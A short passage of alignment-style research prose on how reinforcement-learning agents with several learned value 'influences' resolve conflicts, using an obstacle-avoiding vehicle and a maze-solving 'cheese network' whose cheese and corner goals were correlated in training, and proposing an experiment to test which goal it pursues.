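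Each influence now assigns going straight a value of 0.44, although going straight would be worth 0.72 if that influence alone controlled the vehicle. Training has adjusted each influence's values to account for the other, much as it did for the components when they shared a policy. This is a strong argument against the claim that a mind or network with several values must suffer from destructive interference. An animal's motives have also developed together, through learning and evolution, and the insects and mice had mechanisms for committing to one option that a plain sum lacks.

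But the formula makes this correction only in states that the agent visits during training, and the correction is small for actions it rarely takes. If the vehicle always approached obstacles from slightly to the left, the influence for passing on the right might never have affected what it did. Training would then not have lowered its score for going straight, and the conflict could first appear when the vehicle met an obstacle directly ahead.

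During the cheese network's training, the cheese and the corner were always in nearly the same place, so the training never covered what to do when they were far apart. The network might still handle a new conflict well if it had learned a general habit of committing to one destination. Researchers could test this by removing the walls between the two routes and checking whether the mouse goes to the cheese, goes to the corner, or stops somewhere in between.
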